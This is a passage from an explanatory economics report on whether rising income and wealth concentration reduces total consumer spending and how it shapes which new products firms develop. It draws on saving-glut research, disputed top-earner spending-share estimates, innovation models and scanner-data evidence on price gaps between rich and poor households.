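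American estimates that rank people by wealth may also exaggerate the gap in saving rates. Economists often treat the change in a group's total wealth between two years as its saving, but people move in and out of groups such as the top tenth. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, followed the same families over time and found that the usual method greatly understates most people's saving rates and overstates how unequal those rates are.

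A gap of 40 cents is therefore probably too wide. If it were 10 cents, moving 1 percent of GDP to the wealthy would reduce first-round spending by 0.1 percent of GDP. The shift has also been slow, with the US labour share falling by roughly seven percentage points since the end of the twentieth century. Even with a 40-cent gap, that would reduce first-round spending by about 2.8 percent of business output, or a little over 0.1 percent a year. Almost any other change in the economy could hide an effect that small, which is one reason economists find it hard to measure directly.

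### Where the saved money goes

In the worked example, owners save $210 billion more and workers save $90 billion less, so together they try to save an extra $120 billion. Most of that money goes into banks, funds and bonds. As in the bakery town, total spending does not fall if borrowers or foreign customers spend what the owners did not.

To find borrowers for an extra $120 billion, lenders have to accept a lower interest rate, which makes some projects and purchases worth borrowing for. Keynes would object that if the shops' sales fall first, incomes fall too and people have less to save, so the extra money may never reach the lenders. In practice, then, how much new borrowing offsets the lost spending depends heavily on the central bank, which can lower interest rates directly.

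Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, tried to find out who borrowed in the United States. Their method, which they call unveiling, traces financial assets to the final borrower. For example, a rich household may own shares in a fund that owns a bond that a bank made from mortgages. The household has in effect lent money to families buying homes.

Annual saving by the top 1 percent has risen by 3 to 4 percent of national income since the early 1980s, according to Mian and colleagues. That is very roughly $800 billion to $1 trillion a year in today's economy. Business investment did not rise to match. Instead, the bottom 90 percent and the government saved less or borrowed more, and about half of the financial assets the rich accumulated were claims on household and government debt. A later version of the paper, which uses tax records from 1963 to 2019, adds that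 this saving financed much of the growth in middle-class borrowing before 2008 and in federal debt afterwards.

On this account, people with less income borrowed to keep buying, so inequality did not leave the US economy short of customers for most of the period. The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than the evidence for the flows of lending and borrowing. Looser lending rules could have led families to borrow more whatever the rich were doing, and somebody else must have lent every dollar they borrowed. Mian and colleagues respond by comparing US states, and they say the results point to rising top incomes as a key force.

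### When lower interest rates stop working

A central bank that sees spending weaken and unemployment rise normally cuts interest rates. Suppose a cut of one percentage point adds 1 percent to total spending. A cut of 0.8 points would then offset the 0.8 percent loss in the worked example. Households would buy fewer restaurant meals, and builders and manufacturers would buy more cement and machinery, but total spending and employment would be about the same as before.

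Cutting interest rates to support spending stops working when rates are near zero. Cash pays no interest, so if banks charged much for holding deposits, customers would take out banknotes instead. A few central banks have set rates below zero, but only slightly. The Federal Reserve held its main rate close to zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, and again from March 2020 to March 2022. A euro area country has the same problem at any interest rate, because it cannot cut rates on its own.

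If a country needs a lower interest rate than its central bank can deliver, spending may stay too low for years. The American economist Alvin Hansen called this "secular stagnation" in 1938, using "secular" to mean long-lasting. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, revived the term in 2013.

*Inequality and Aggregate Demand* (Auclert and Rognlie, 2018) shows how inequality can cause a slump. In its model, households have different and uncertain incomes, and employers do not easily cut wages. If the central bank does not react, a temporary rise in inequality reduces spending by an amount that depends on how fast the marginal propensity to consume falls as income rises. The worked example does this calculation for two groups. A permanent rise in inequality lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. If the central bank cannot cut rates that far, output can stay depressed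 permanently, and the loss is large for plausible values of the model's inputs. Business investment and government borrowing make the slump milder because both absorb savings.

The years after 2008 are the best real example. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2025) studied the weak recovery in consumer spending and found that households spent less out of their growing wealth than in the past, partly because high earners held so much of it. Interest rates were already near zero, so the Federal Reserve could not raise spending in the usual way by cutting them. But banks were also repairing their losses and families were paying off mortgages, so inequality was at most one of several causes.

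Borrowing can also reduce spending later, the main idea of *Indebted Demand* (2021), also by Mian, Straub and Sufi. Suppose a working family borrows $10,000 from a wealthy one and spends it. At 5 percent interest, it pays the lender $500 a year. With the spending habits of the worked example, shops lose $200 in sales a year for as long as the debt lasts. The family can make up for this by borrowing more, or interest rates can fall. At 2.5 percent, the yearly loss is only $100.

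Mian, Straub and Sufi's model, which Sufi summarised in slides for ABFER, an Asian research network in economics and finance, has two family lines with identical tastes. One line owns more of the assets that produce income, and wealth passes to the heirs. Families care about the wealth they hold as well as what they consume, and wealth matters more to them as they get richer, so the richer line saves more and lends to the other. Growing inequality raises debt and lowers interest rates. When the central bank cuts rates to support spending, people borrow more, and their larger debts make the next shortage of spending more likely. Eventually rates reach their lower limit. They argue that redistribution would then help more than further cheap credit.

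The argument that total spending falls when income moves to the wealthy depends on lenders spending less than borrowers out of a lasting rise in income. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that lenders save a larger share of their income on average. Interest rates have also risen sharply since 2022 while wealth has become more concentrated, although the argument implies that rates should fall. Large federal deficits could explain both the high rates and the strong spending, since the government has been absorbing savings that would otherwise have pushed rates down.

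Interest rates in the United States in 2026 are far above their lower limit. Zandi (2026), in *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer*, put the interest rate on ten-year government bonds at 4.6 percent in July. Inflation was 4.2 percent in May, and investors thought the Federal Reserve was more likely to raise rates than to cut them. The Federal Reserve is therefore worried about too much spending. If income moved to owners now and spending weakened, it would have plenty of room to cut rates.

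### Do the top fifth do 59 percent of the spending?

The most widely quoted figure in this debate measures top earners' share of consumer spending, not total spending. Saaka (2026), in *The Top 20% Are Carrying the U.S. Economy. Here's the Split*, reported in October that the top fifth of American earners account for 59 percent of consumer spending, and credited the economic research firm Moody's Analytics. The figure matches Moody's estimate for the third quarter of 2025. In a sharp critique, the consultancy Beacon Economics notes that Moody's chief economist, Mark Zandi, had already announced that estimate online as "nearly 60%".

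Moody's calculated the figure by subtracting each income group's saving from its after-tax income and counting the rest as spending, not by adding up what people buy. Horwich (2026) explains the method in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. To estimate saving, Moody's divides the Federal Reserve's national totals for each kind of asset and debt among income groups, using the Federal Reserve's survey of family finances, and then measures how each group's assets and debts change.

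Any error in estimated income or saving therefore becomes an error in estimated spending. Hoyt (2023), in *Who Holds the Excess Savings?*, described a puzzling result in Moody's own saving estimates. Most of the money households had drawn from their pandemic savings seemed to have come from high earners, although economists would expect poorer families to run out first. Hoyt thought the result might be right, but warned that Moody's had assumed each group's share of assets stayed at its 2019 level. If the method wrongly shows rich households running down their savings, it also overstates their spending.

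Taxes were a larger problem. Moody's originally estimated that the top tenth accounted for 49.2 percent of spending in mid-2025. After it changed its method to reflect taxes, it put the share for all of 2025 at 45.8 percent, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. Zandi told Bloomberg, "I wouldn't die on the hill of the top 10% accounting for 45%". He was much more confident that the share had risen over the past 30 to 35 years.

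Hoham and Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas repeated the calculation with their own tax adjustment in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*. They also found a high share of spending for the top fifth, but a much smaller rise in that share. The official spending survey gives a far lower figure.

| Estimate | Top fifth's share of spending | Change over time |
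|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics, third quarter of 2025 | 59% | Large rise since 1989 |
| Hoham and Yang, 2020 to mid-2025 | 57% | Up from 53% in the 1990s |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 2025 | 39% | Almost none in 35 years |
| Gindelsky and Martin, 2017 | 35.5% | Stable since 2004 |

The official survey also has serious flaws. It captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts, and the richest people are the least willing to answer questions about money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures* adjusts for this by raising the spending of the top 5 percent of spenders and scaling every category up to the national total. Even after these adjustments, the top tenth's share of spending was 25.7 percent in 2023, slightly below the 26.3 percent in 2000.

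Most of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the top fifth's share of income. Households saved 3.8 percent of their after-tax income in September 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Disposable Personal Income* (2026), so they spent about $96 of every $100. If the top fifth accounted for 59 percent of that spending, it spent nearly $57. Beacon Economics, citing the Congressional Budget Office, estimates that the top fifth receives about half of after-tax income, or $50. It would then be spending about $7 more than it earned while everyone else saved about a fifth of their income, which is not believable. Hoham and Yang use a survey in which the top fifth gets 60 percent of income. In that case, the top fifth would save a little over $3 of its $60, so the 59 percent figure is possible.

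Even then, the 59 percent figure does not support the argument that wealth concentration reduces total spending. It implies that the top fifth of earners save only 5 or 6 percent of their income, so it is hard to use it to show that the rich dominate spending and also claim that they hoard their income. If the official figures are closer to the truth, high earners do save much more, but their share of spending has hardly changed.

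Recent growth is similarly disputed. Zandi says that over three years the top fifth's spending grew by close to 4 percent a year after inflation, while everyone else's barely grew. Fortune (2026) reported the same pattern from one of his notes in June. But the gap is much smaller in the New York Federal Reserve's data on 200,000 households, which Horwich reviews. In those data, retail spending since 2020 grew by 36 percent for the top third and 29 percent for the bottom third, before inflation. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics that the wealthiest households' share of spending has been roughly stable at 40 percent for 25 years.

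All sides agree that total spending has kept growing. Zandi puts the growth at about 2 percent a year after inflation, close to what he thinks the economy can sustain. If a town spends $100 a week and the richest fifth's share rises from $40 to $57, shops may need to stock different things and some may close, but the town still spends $100.

Concentration could change how steady spending is. Zandi worries that the top group's spending depends on share prices, which have risen quickly, and that the group would cut back if the market fell. Hoham and Yang tested this by simulating American households' spending under the levels of concentration in 1998 and 2022. In the more concentrated economy, a year in which assets earned nothing reduced spending more, because wealthy people live partly off their assets. A rise in unemployment from 4 to 6 percent reduced it less, because the people who lost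 their jobs had accounted for a smaller share of spending. Both differences were small, and the extra concentration made little difference when the two shocks happened together.

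## In theory, does inequality help or hinder the creation of new markets?

If total spending holds up, as it mostly has in the United States, but more of it comes from the rich, firms might launch more new products, fewer, or just different ones. Several economic models of this choice give conflicting answers. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what rich people do with extra money once they own most of what is on sale.

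### Why the standard models give no answer

In most models of economic growth, rich and poor households buy the same things in the same proportions, so a household with ten times the income buys ten times as much of everything. Economists call such preferences homothetic. If everyone spends 2 percent of their income on phones, a town with a total income of $1 million spends $20,000 on phones, however unequal its incomes are. Zweimüller and Brunner (2005) point out in *Innovation and Growth with Rich and Poor Consumers* that assuming homothetic preferences rules out any effect of inequality on research.

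In practice, a family with ten times the income of another does not buy ten times as many refrigerators, but it does buy things the other family goes without. *The Macroeconomics of Model T* (Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller, 2013) cites American spending data in which the richest income class bought about twice as many different goods as the poorest.

The models below therefore mostly assume that people buy one unit of a good or do without it. Richer people are willing to pay more for that unit, because they give up less that matters to them when they spend $40. A firm with a new product can sell to a few people at a high price or to many at a low one.

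Inequality raises what the rich will pay for a new good, which rewards inventing it (the price effect). It also lowers the number of people who can afford the good, which discourages making it for a mass market (the market-size effect). In *Is Inequality Harmful for Innovation and Growth?*, Foellmi and Zweimüller (2016) trace the price effect to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1953 that progressive taxes would discourage innovation by cutting what rich people would pay for new goods. They trace the market-size effect to Jacob Schmookler, who stressed in 1966 how much inventors depend on large markets.

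### One product in two societies

Take two societies, each with 10 rich and 90 poor people, and a new product that costs 200 to develop. In the unequal society, the rich would pay up to 40 each and the poor up to 3. In the more equal one, the rich would pay up to 22 each and the poor up to 5. The most that all 100 people together would pay is 670 in both societies.

The table shows what a firm earns before it pays the development cost.

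| Cost of making one unit | Society | Sell only to the rich | Sell to everyone | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unequal | 390 | 200 | Luxury for 10 people |
| 1 | More equal | 210 | 400 | Mass product for 100 people |
| 10 | Unequal | 300 | Loss | Luxury for 10 people |
| 10 | More equal | 120 | Loss | Nobody develops it |

When the product is cheap to make, both societies get it and the inventor does about equally well in each, but ten times as many people own one in the more equal society. When it costs 10 to make, the poor in both societies cannot pay even the production cost, and only the unequal society has customers rich enough to cover the development cost.

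Different numbers can easily reverse this. If a unit costs 1 to make but development costs 395, only the more equal society gets the product, because 400 covers the cost and 390 doesn't. The example therefore can't show which case is more common. Unlike the full models, it also leaves out that a firm can sell to the rich first and cut its price later, and that what people will pay depends on what else they could buy.

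### When firms cannot choose their price

The price effect disappears if a firm has to accept the going price. Suppose village shoemakers sell shoes for 3 a pair. A factory could make them for 1 but would cost 150 to build, so it needs 75 customers to break even. The ten richest people won't pay the factory more than 3, however much they value shoes, because they can buy them from the shoemakers at that price.

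In *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) asked when a poor country can switch to factory production. They argued that where foreign trade is expensive, factories must cover their set-up costs from sales at home. For that to happen, a leading sector such as farming or exports has to grow and bring in income, and enough people have to share that income to create demand for many different manufactured goods. If a few landowners receive it all, most factories never find enough customers.

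Murphy and colleagues assume away the price effect, as Foellmi and Zweimüller note, so greater equality can only help in their model. The condition about trade also matters because a software company can sell to the whole world at little extra cost. Its market doesn't shrink much when workers in its own country get poorer, unless workers in other countries do too.

### What the rich do with extra money

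In the model in *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations* (Foellmi and Zweimüller, 2006), firms set their own prices. People meet their basic needs before buying luxuries, so only the rich buy the newest goods. A firm that invents a product sells it to the rich, raises the price as their incomes grow, and later cuts the price to one the poor can afford.

The firm therefore gets both markets, and inequality mainly changes the timing. If income moves from the poor to the rich, the firm earns more in the early years but waits longer for its mass market. At 5 percent interest, a dollar of profit ten years from now is worth 61 cents today, so the early gains count for more. The mass market is also less valuable because the firm has to cut its price to reach it. Inventing new goods therefore becomes more profitable, and growth rises. Growth also rises if the rich become fewer and individually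 richer while the poor earn the same as before.

Counting workers also illustrates the result. Suppose there are 100 households and 100 workers, and it takes one worker to make the full range of products for one household. The 10 rich households buy everything, which takes 10 workers. The 90 poor households can each afford 90 percent of the range, which takes 81. The other 9 workers do research. If income moves to the rich, and the poor can then afford only 80 percent of the range, making their goods takes 72 workers. That leaves 18 for research, so the number of products grows twice as fast.

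A transfer from the poor to the rich might eventually benefit the poor. Suppose it raises the number of researchers from 9 to 18, and so the yearly growth in the range of products from 2 to 4 percent. After about six years, the poor would have as many products as they would have had without the transfer. Foellmi and Zweimüller show that the poor can gain if people are patient and the poor are not too far behind the rich, but very poor people always lose.

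The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that everyone who leaves production finds work in research, so the model has no unemployment and can't show the shortage of customers that worried Keynes. The second is that the rich already buy every product and have nothing else to buy, so more income only makes them willing to pay more for the newest products. Foellmi and Zweimüller acknowledged that if the rich could buy good substitutes instead, the price effect might be too weak to encourage innovation.

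Their 2016 paper includes such substitutes. In its model, anyone can make any product by a traditional method, and an innovator can make it more cheaply. Nobody pays an innovator more than the traditional producer charges, so the innovator's productivity lead limits the price. In the example of the two societies, suppose a traditional producer offers the same good for 10 and the innovator can make it for 1. Selling only to the rich now earns 90, so the innovator sells to everyone in both societies. This earns 400 in the more equal society and 200 in the unequal one, and the 200 only just covers the development cost.

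The richest households in this model can afford every innovative product and spend the rest of their money on traditional ones. All other households can afford only some of the innovative products. The effect of inequality depends on who loses and who gains:

- If income moves from a poorer to a richer household and neither can afford all the innovative products, growth rises, because the richer household pays higher mark-ups.
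- If income moves from a household that cannot afford them all to one that can, growth falls, because the money leaves the innovators' markets.
- If income moves between two households that can both afford everything, growth doesn't change.

When innovators have a large productivity lead, they can charge so much that only the very richest households can buy every innovative product, and nearly any transfer of income to richer households helps growth, as in the 2006 model. When the lead is small, many households already have all of these products, and inequality is more likely to harm growth. Innovators would benefit most if income went to households that can almost afford every product.

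The effect of automation on innovators therefore depends on who receives the gains. Innovators benefit if a cashier's lost wages go to a software engineer who is still saving for the latest gadgets, but if the wages go to a billionaire who has already bought every new product she wants, innovators lose the cashier's spending and the billionaire buys nothing more from them.

New products can also face competition from older versions of the same product. In Zweimüller and Brunner's model, firms keep improving one good, and the rich may buy the newest version while the poor buy the one before it. When the poor have more money, the seller of the older version can charge more, which lets the seller of the newest version charge more too. Each leading firm also expects to become the seller of the older version once a rival overtakes it, so its later profits depend on what the poor can pay. Zweimüller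 and Brunner conclude that greater equality generally encourages innovation. Their result is about better versions of a familiar product, such as each year's phones, rather than entirely new kinds of product.

Comparisons between countries have not settled whether inequality helps or hinders new markets. According to Foellmi and Zweimüller's review, early studies found that more equal countries grew faster, but later ones had mixed results. One found that inequality was associated with faster growth in rich countries and slower growth in poor ones. These studies measure growth, which depends on schools, banks and politics as well as on new products, so even a clear result would not show how inequality affects new markets.

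### The craftsman's customers

The newest model resembles Sismondi's account, in which the rich buy finer articles from a few skilled craftsmen. Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026) assume in *The Innovation Engel Curve* that people want only so much of each mass-market product. Households that have reached this limit spend any extra income on exclusive goods and services, which take a lot of labour to produce.

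When more income goes to the top, more households reach the limit of what they will buy of mass-market products. The makers of these products can charge higher prices, since these customers no longer buy less when the price rises. But the firms sell fewer goods, and unless their mark-ups were already very high, their profits fall. Producers of exclusive goods also bid up wages, which raises the mass-market firms' costs. Because profits are lower, fewer firms develop new mass-market products, and growth slows.

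Carvalho and colleagues support the model with data on 2.1 billion transactions by 604,499 American households from 2015 to 2019, which they matched to the US patent records of the businesses paid. The top 1 percent of households by income spent their money at firms with fewer important patents. Their spending was 35 percent less innovation-intensive than other households' when each patent was weighted by how often later patents cite it, and 22 percent less when measured by the estimated financial value of listed companies' patents.

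US growth per person slowed from 2.13 percent a year in the 1980s to 1.65 percent in the 2010s. Carvalho and colleagues calculate that inequality explains 40 percent of the slowdown, or about 0.2 percentage points a year.

That figure depends heavily on assuming that growth comes only from new mass-market products and that nobody invents new kinds of exclusive goods. This rules out the usual story in which rich buyers pay for early, expensive versions of things that everyone later owns. Patents are also an imperfect guide. The data record where people shopped, so a television bought from a supermarket is matched to the supermarket's patents rather than the manufacturer's. Hotels and restaurants can also open new markets without patenting anything.

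Some evidence points the other way. Xavier Jaravel's study of US shops, which Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* summarises, found that product variety grew faster for higher-income households. It looked at households earning more than $100,000, a much larger group than the top 1 percent. Both findings could be true if well-off families attract new products and the very rich mostly buy other things.

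### How a luxury becomes a mass product

In the models so far, firms reach poorer customers mainly by cutting the price. But a product can also become cheaper to make, sometimes because firms get better at making it. In *The Rise of Mass Consumption Societies*, Matsuyama (2002) describes industries taking off one after another as lower costs bring in new buyers, whose purchases lower costs further.

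Early sales to the rich can create a mass market if incomes are neither too equal nor too unequal. Suppose a washing machine costs 100 to make at first, and 40 once ten families have bought one. If every family would pay at most 60, nobody buys the first machines and the cost never falls. If ten rich families would pay 100 and everyone else only 20, only the rich buy one. If ten rich families would pay 100 and everyone else 45, the first ten sales lower the cost enough for the whole town to buy one.

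Foellmi and colleagues add to this process the decision of whether to pay to find the cheaper method. Their model has two kinds of innovation. Product innovation brings a new good to market, and at first only the rich can afford it. Process innovation finds a way to make a simpler, cheaper version for the mass market.

Their main example is the car industry. The brothers Charles and Frank Duryea founded the first American car manufacturer in 1893, and Oldsmobile and Cadillac followed in 1902 and 1903, but cars remained a luxury for the very rich. In 1908 Ford introduced the Model T, a plain, low-priced car made with interchangeable parts and later on assembly lines. Ford had built more than 15 million of them by 1927. The share of US households that owned a car rose from about 1 percent in 1908 to 50 percent in 1924.

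Foellmi and colleagues found a similar pattern in other products:

| Product | 1% of US households owned one | 50% owned one | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1908 | 1924 | 16 |
| Refrigerator | 1925 | 1938 | 13 |
| Television | 1948 | 1953 | 5 |
| Computer | about 1980 | about 2000 | about 20 |

In 1922 a home refrigerator cost about $700, more than a Model T at $450. The histories of these products don't show what level of inequality is best for new markets, because cars spread in the 1910s and 1920s, when American wealth was very concentrated, and televisions spread in the 1950s, when the country was much more equal.

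Ford is also famous for paying high wages, supposedly so that his workers could buy his cars. They may have bought some, but they could only have been a tiny part of the market for 15 million cars, and nearly all the buyers got their wages from other employers.

### Two kinds of inequality

In the Model T paper, "more inequality" can mean two things. Suppose 10 rich people have incomes of 55 each and 90 poor people have 5 each, for a total of 1,000. The gap between them could widen, with the poor falling to 4 each and the rich rising to 64. Or the rich group could shrink, leaving 5 people with 105 each and 95 with 5 each. Total income is still 1,000 in both cases, but in the second, the people who were already poor lose nothing.

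When the gap between rich and poor widens, the rich will pay more for new luxuries and the poor will pay less for cheap versions, so firms put more effort into product innovation and turn fewer luxuries into mass products. If the rich are a smaller group, each of them will also pay more, but luxuries have fewer buyers and cheap versions have more, so mass production may rise or fall.

Inequality can raise or lower growth, depending on the effects of mass production. Making more goods for the poor uses workers who could otherwise do research, but it may teach firms methods that make the whole economy more productive. If the learning matters more, a wider gap between rich and poor slows growth, while a smaller rich group may speed it up or slow it down. If the loss of potential researchers matters more, both kinds of inequality speed up growth.

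Foellmi and colleagues offer Japan as suggestive evidence. After the Second World War, income stayed much less concentrated in Japan than in the United States, and a survey of inventors found that Japanese research focused more on process innovation than American research did. The comparison covers only two countries, so many other differences between them could explain this.

Automation that lowers wages looks like the case of a widening gap. The recent American rise in wealth concentration fits neither case neatly, since most of the top 1 percent's gain came from households just above the middle. Foellmi and colleagues also consider an economy with a middle class. If the middle class can afford only mass products, moving income from it to the rich shifts research away from cheap versions, much as a wider gap does. If the middle class also buys some luxuries, the same transfer can speed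 up growth where product innovation is the main source of progress, because the rich pay more for new goods and fewer workers are needed to make luxuries for the middle class.

### Who launches the cheap version

A firm that sells a luxury product often has the least reason to launch a cheaper version. Suppose a product costs 10 to make, and a firm sells it to 10 rich people for 40 each. The other 90 people are poor and would pay at most 6, which is less than it costs to make. The firm could also offer them a version that is half as good and costs 1 to make. They would pay 3 each for it, so the firm would make a profit of 180.

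But the rich could buy the cheap version too. It is worth 20 to them, so at a price of 3 they would be 17 better off. To keep them buying the original, the firm has to match that deal by cutting its price from 40 to 23. It loses 17 on each of 10 sales, or 170, so the cheap version adds only 10 to its profit. An outsider with no luxury sales to protect would earn the full 180. If the cheap version costs 100 to develop, the outsider will launch it and the original firm won't.

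When the model allows outsiders to enter, they do all the process innovation, and more luxuries become mass products. Foellmi and colleagues note that different companies often make the original product and the later mass product, as in the car industry. But a dominant firm may be able to prevent outsiders from entering.

Easy entry can also discourage invention. Once the outsider arrives, the original firm can charge only 23 and earns 130 instead of 300. If the luxury costs 200 to develop, an inventor with no rival makes 100, but one who faces a cheap rival straight away loses 70. Nobody who expected such a rival would invent the luxury, so an outsider would have nothing to copy.

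## Do firms in fact design new products for richer customers?

The most detailed evidence on whom firms design for comes from supermarket checkout data. For example, American sales of organic food grew by 11.2 percent a year between 2004 and 2015, compared with 2.8 percent for all food, as better-off households bought more of it. Despite the rising demand, organic food became cheaper relative to ordinary food. Organic spinach cost 60 percent more than ordinary spinach in 2004 and only 7 percent more in 2015.

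Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, argues that rising incomes, especially at the top, increased demand for premium goods across American shops, and that firms responded with new premium products. In his account, the extra competition held down the prices of existing premium goods.

### What the barcodes recorded

Jaravel used two datasets from the market research firm Nielsen. One records the purchases of about 50,000 households, which scanned the barcodes of what they bought and reported their incomes. The other covers sales at more than 45,000 stores from 2006. He sorted the goods into 1,042 narrow categories, such as ricotta cheese or bathroom scales, and for much of the analysis split each category into ten price bands. He then compared households by income, with the bottom fifth earning less than about $20,000 a year and the top fifth more than about $100,000.

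For products that stayed on sale from one year to the next, prices rose by 1.87 percent a year for the poorest fifth of households and 1.21 percent for the richest fifth, a gap of 0.661 percentage points. At these rates, a basket that cost $100 at the start would cost the poorest fifth about $123 after 11 years and the richest fifth about $114.

New products also make people better off if they prefer them to the old ones, even when no price changes. Households in the bottom fifth spent about 8 percent of their money on new products and those in the top fifth nearly 10 percent, while products about to disappear made up about 2 percent for both. Economists turn such figures into an equivalent price change by multiplying the cost of the basket by:

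((1 − *n*) / (1 − *d*)) to the power of 1/(*σ* − 1)

Here *n* is the share spent on new products, *d* is the share spent on disappearing ones, and *σ* measures how easily shoppers switch between products in a category. With Jaravel's median *σ* of 5.7, the new variety is worth a price cut of about 1.3 percent a year to the bottom fifth and 1.8 percent to the top fifth. His full calculation, done category by category, gives a smaller difference and a total gap of 0.885 points a year. This figure is less certain than the 0.661 because it ranges from 0.74 if shoppers see products as close substitutes to about 1.0 if they don't.

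Barcoded goods made up only about 7 to 13 percent of household spending, so Jaravel repeated the comparison with official price and spending data for 256 categories that cover everything households buy, including rent and health care. The gap was 0.368 points a year. This may be too low because the official categories are broad. For example, a family that buys budget pasta and one that buys an expensive brand are both assigned the average price increase for pasta. When Jaravel merged the 256 categories into 22, the measured gap shrank by about 80 percent.

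The gap also affected public benefits. In Equitable Growth's *Product innovations and inflation in the U.S. retail sector have magnified inequality*, Jaravel calculated that food stamp benefits rose by 24.8 percent between 2004 and 2015 because they were linked to an index of overall food prices. They would have risen by 35.5 percent if they had been linked to the prices that eligible households faced. Cheaper organic food lowered the official index, although most people on food stamps did not buy organic food.

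### Did demand bring the products?

Prices rose more slowly in the categories that grew fastest, but this alone does not show that demand was the cause, because a category may grow when its products become better or cheaper. Jaravel therefore used changes in demand that came from population shifts rather than from the products themselves.

Suppose retired people buy 60 percent of the expensive soup and 20 percent of the cheap soup. If the number of retired people grows by 3 percent a year and no other group grows, demand for expensive soup should rise by 1.8 percent a year and demand for cheap soup by 0.6 percent. The soup makers did nothing to cause this 1.2-point difference. Jaravel made this calculation for 7,326 groups of households, defined by age, education, race, state and whether they had children. He kept each group's shopping habits as they were in 2004–2006 and let only its size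 change.

When demand grew by one extra percentage point a year, prices of existing products rose 0.42 points less. With new variety included, prices rose 0.62 points less. In the soup example, the price of expensive soup would rise about half a point a year less than that of cheap soup.

The method fails if the groups that grew fastest also bought goods that are unusually easy or hard to improve. Older people, for example, may be slower to try new products. Jaravel checked this by comparing only households of similar age, then of similar education, and so on. The effect on existing products shrank in some versions, to as little as 0.23 points, but never disappeared.

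Jaravel estimates that thinner profit margins, caused by competition from new rivals, explain between half and all of the slower price growth, depending on how he assumes firms compete.

He also compared states to separate the effect of a market's size from the effect of its growth. Growing demand attracted new products and slowed price rises, but size alone did neither. Customers with stagnating incomes may together spend a great deal, but firms have already entered their market and have little reason to keep adding products. In this respect the evidence supports the third step of the argument, that firms cater to richer customers and neglect poorer ones.

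Jaravel then calculated how much of the gap in price rises came from changes in Americans' incomes. Using the growth in the number and earnings of households in each income group, he predicted a gap of 0.34 percentage points, just over half of the 0.66 he observed. When he included product variety, he predicted a gap of 0.49 points, compared with the 0.88 he observed.

That share includes the effects of economic growth as well as inequality. When a whole country gets richer, more families pass $100,000 and buy premium goods, even if inequality stays the same. In a longer series with broader categories, Jaravel found the gap as far back as 1953, long before the recent rise in inequality. The "over half" is therefore an upper limit on inequality's effect through his mechanism, and he doesn't estimate that effect separately.

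Nor does the study single out the owners of technology fortunes, since its top fifth includes households with $110,000 a year.

Most of the products in the study are groceries and household goods, and any new barcode counts as a new product, even a new flavour of yoghurt. Jaravel measured how firms add products to existing markets, not how often they open new ones. He says little about services such as restaurants and banking, and nothing about apps or search engines, which have no barcode and often no price. He also warns that luxuries may turn into mass products more often in cars and consumer electronics than in packaged goods. Even organic spinach fits that pattern fairly well, because many more families can afford to pay 7 percent extra than 60 percent extra.

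### Which firms serve the better-off

Jaravel's work does not establish who makes the premium products. Faber and Fally (2017), in *Firm Heterogeneity in Consumption Baskets*, used the same Nielsen records for 2006 to 2014 to trace each household's purchases to the producers. Within the same narrow product group, the richest fifth of households bought from producers on average 20 percent larger than those the poorest fifth bought from.

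Large producers offer better value for money, which attracts poorer shoppers because they are somewhat more sensitive to price. But large producers can also spread the fixed costs of better products, such as design, over more sales, which gives them a reason to serve richer shoppers. Faber and Fally estimate that the second effect is stronger, so the most productive firms aim at the tastes of richer households. The richest fifth get products of about 22 percent higher quality and pay about 10 percent less for a given level of quality.

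The largest producers still take the biggest share of spending in every income group, so firms can aim at richer tastes and still serve everyone else. Faber and Fally found similar or larger differences for household appliances, medicines, and video, audio and software purchases. These categories are the closest their data come to technology products.

They also used a model to simulate raising the tax rate on the richest households from about 30 to 50 percent. Firms in the model adjusted their products to the new income distribution, and retail prices rose by 3 percentage points less for the poorest fifth than for the richest fifth. This implies that firms would respond to redistribution as well as to inequality, though no country has tested the prediction.

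Technology changes faster in computers. According to Jaravel's summary of a 2014 paper by Alon Eizenberg on the US home computer market, rapid improvements in processors mostly benefited the 20 percent of buyers who cared least about price. This finding covers who gained when the new chips arrived and doesn't show who could afford them ten years later.

Medicines show that customers do not need to be rich to attract innovation. In a 2004 paper, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used changes in the age of the US population to show that more new drugs arrived in categories whose potential market was growing. An ageing population enlarges the market for heart medicines even if nobody gets richer. Patients also need less money of their own when insurers pay much of the bill, as the US government has done for many older patients since Medicare Part D began in 2006.

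### Why cheap brands rose faster after 2020

The price gap became much more visible when inflation returned. Cavallo and Kryvtsov (2024), in *Price Discounts and Cheapflation During the Post-Pandemic Inflation Surge*, collected food prices from the websites of 91 large retailers in ten countries. They ranked similar products, such as different kinds of eggs, by price per unit in 2019. In the United States, prices rose by 30 percent for the cheapest quarter of products between January 2020 and May 2024, and by 22 percent for the most expensive quarter. The difference was 6 percentage points in Britain and 14 in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

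The prices of cheaper products can rise by a larger percentage simply because firms pass on higher costs dollar for dollar, not because they are squeezing their poorest customers. Suppose the beans in a bag of coffee become 50 cents more expensive and every roaster adds 50 cents to the price. A $5 bag goes up by 10 percent and a $10 bag by 5 percent. Sangani (2026, *Cheapflation Cycles*) found that American coffee prices behave this way, and that the same rule fits food prices in general.

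*When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Sangani's study, reports that the poorest fifth of households pay 24 percent less for coffee than the richest fifth. Their food prices rose 2.4 percentage points more over 2021–2023. Equal increases in cents across cheap and expensive varieties, together with differences in which foods people buy, explain 70 percent of the variation in this inflation gap over time.

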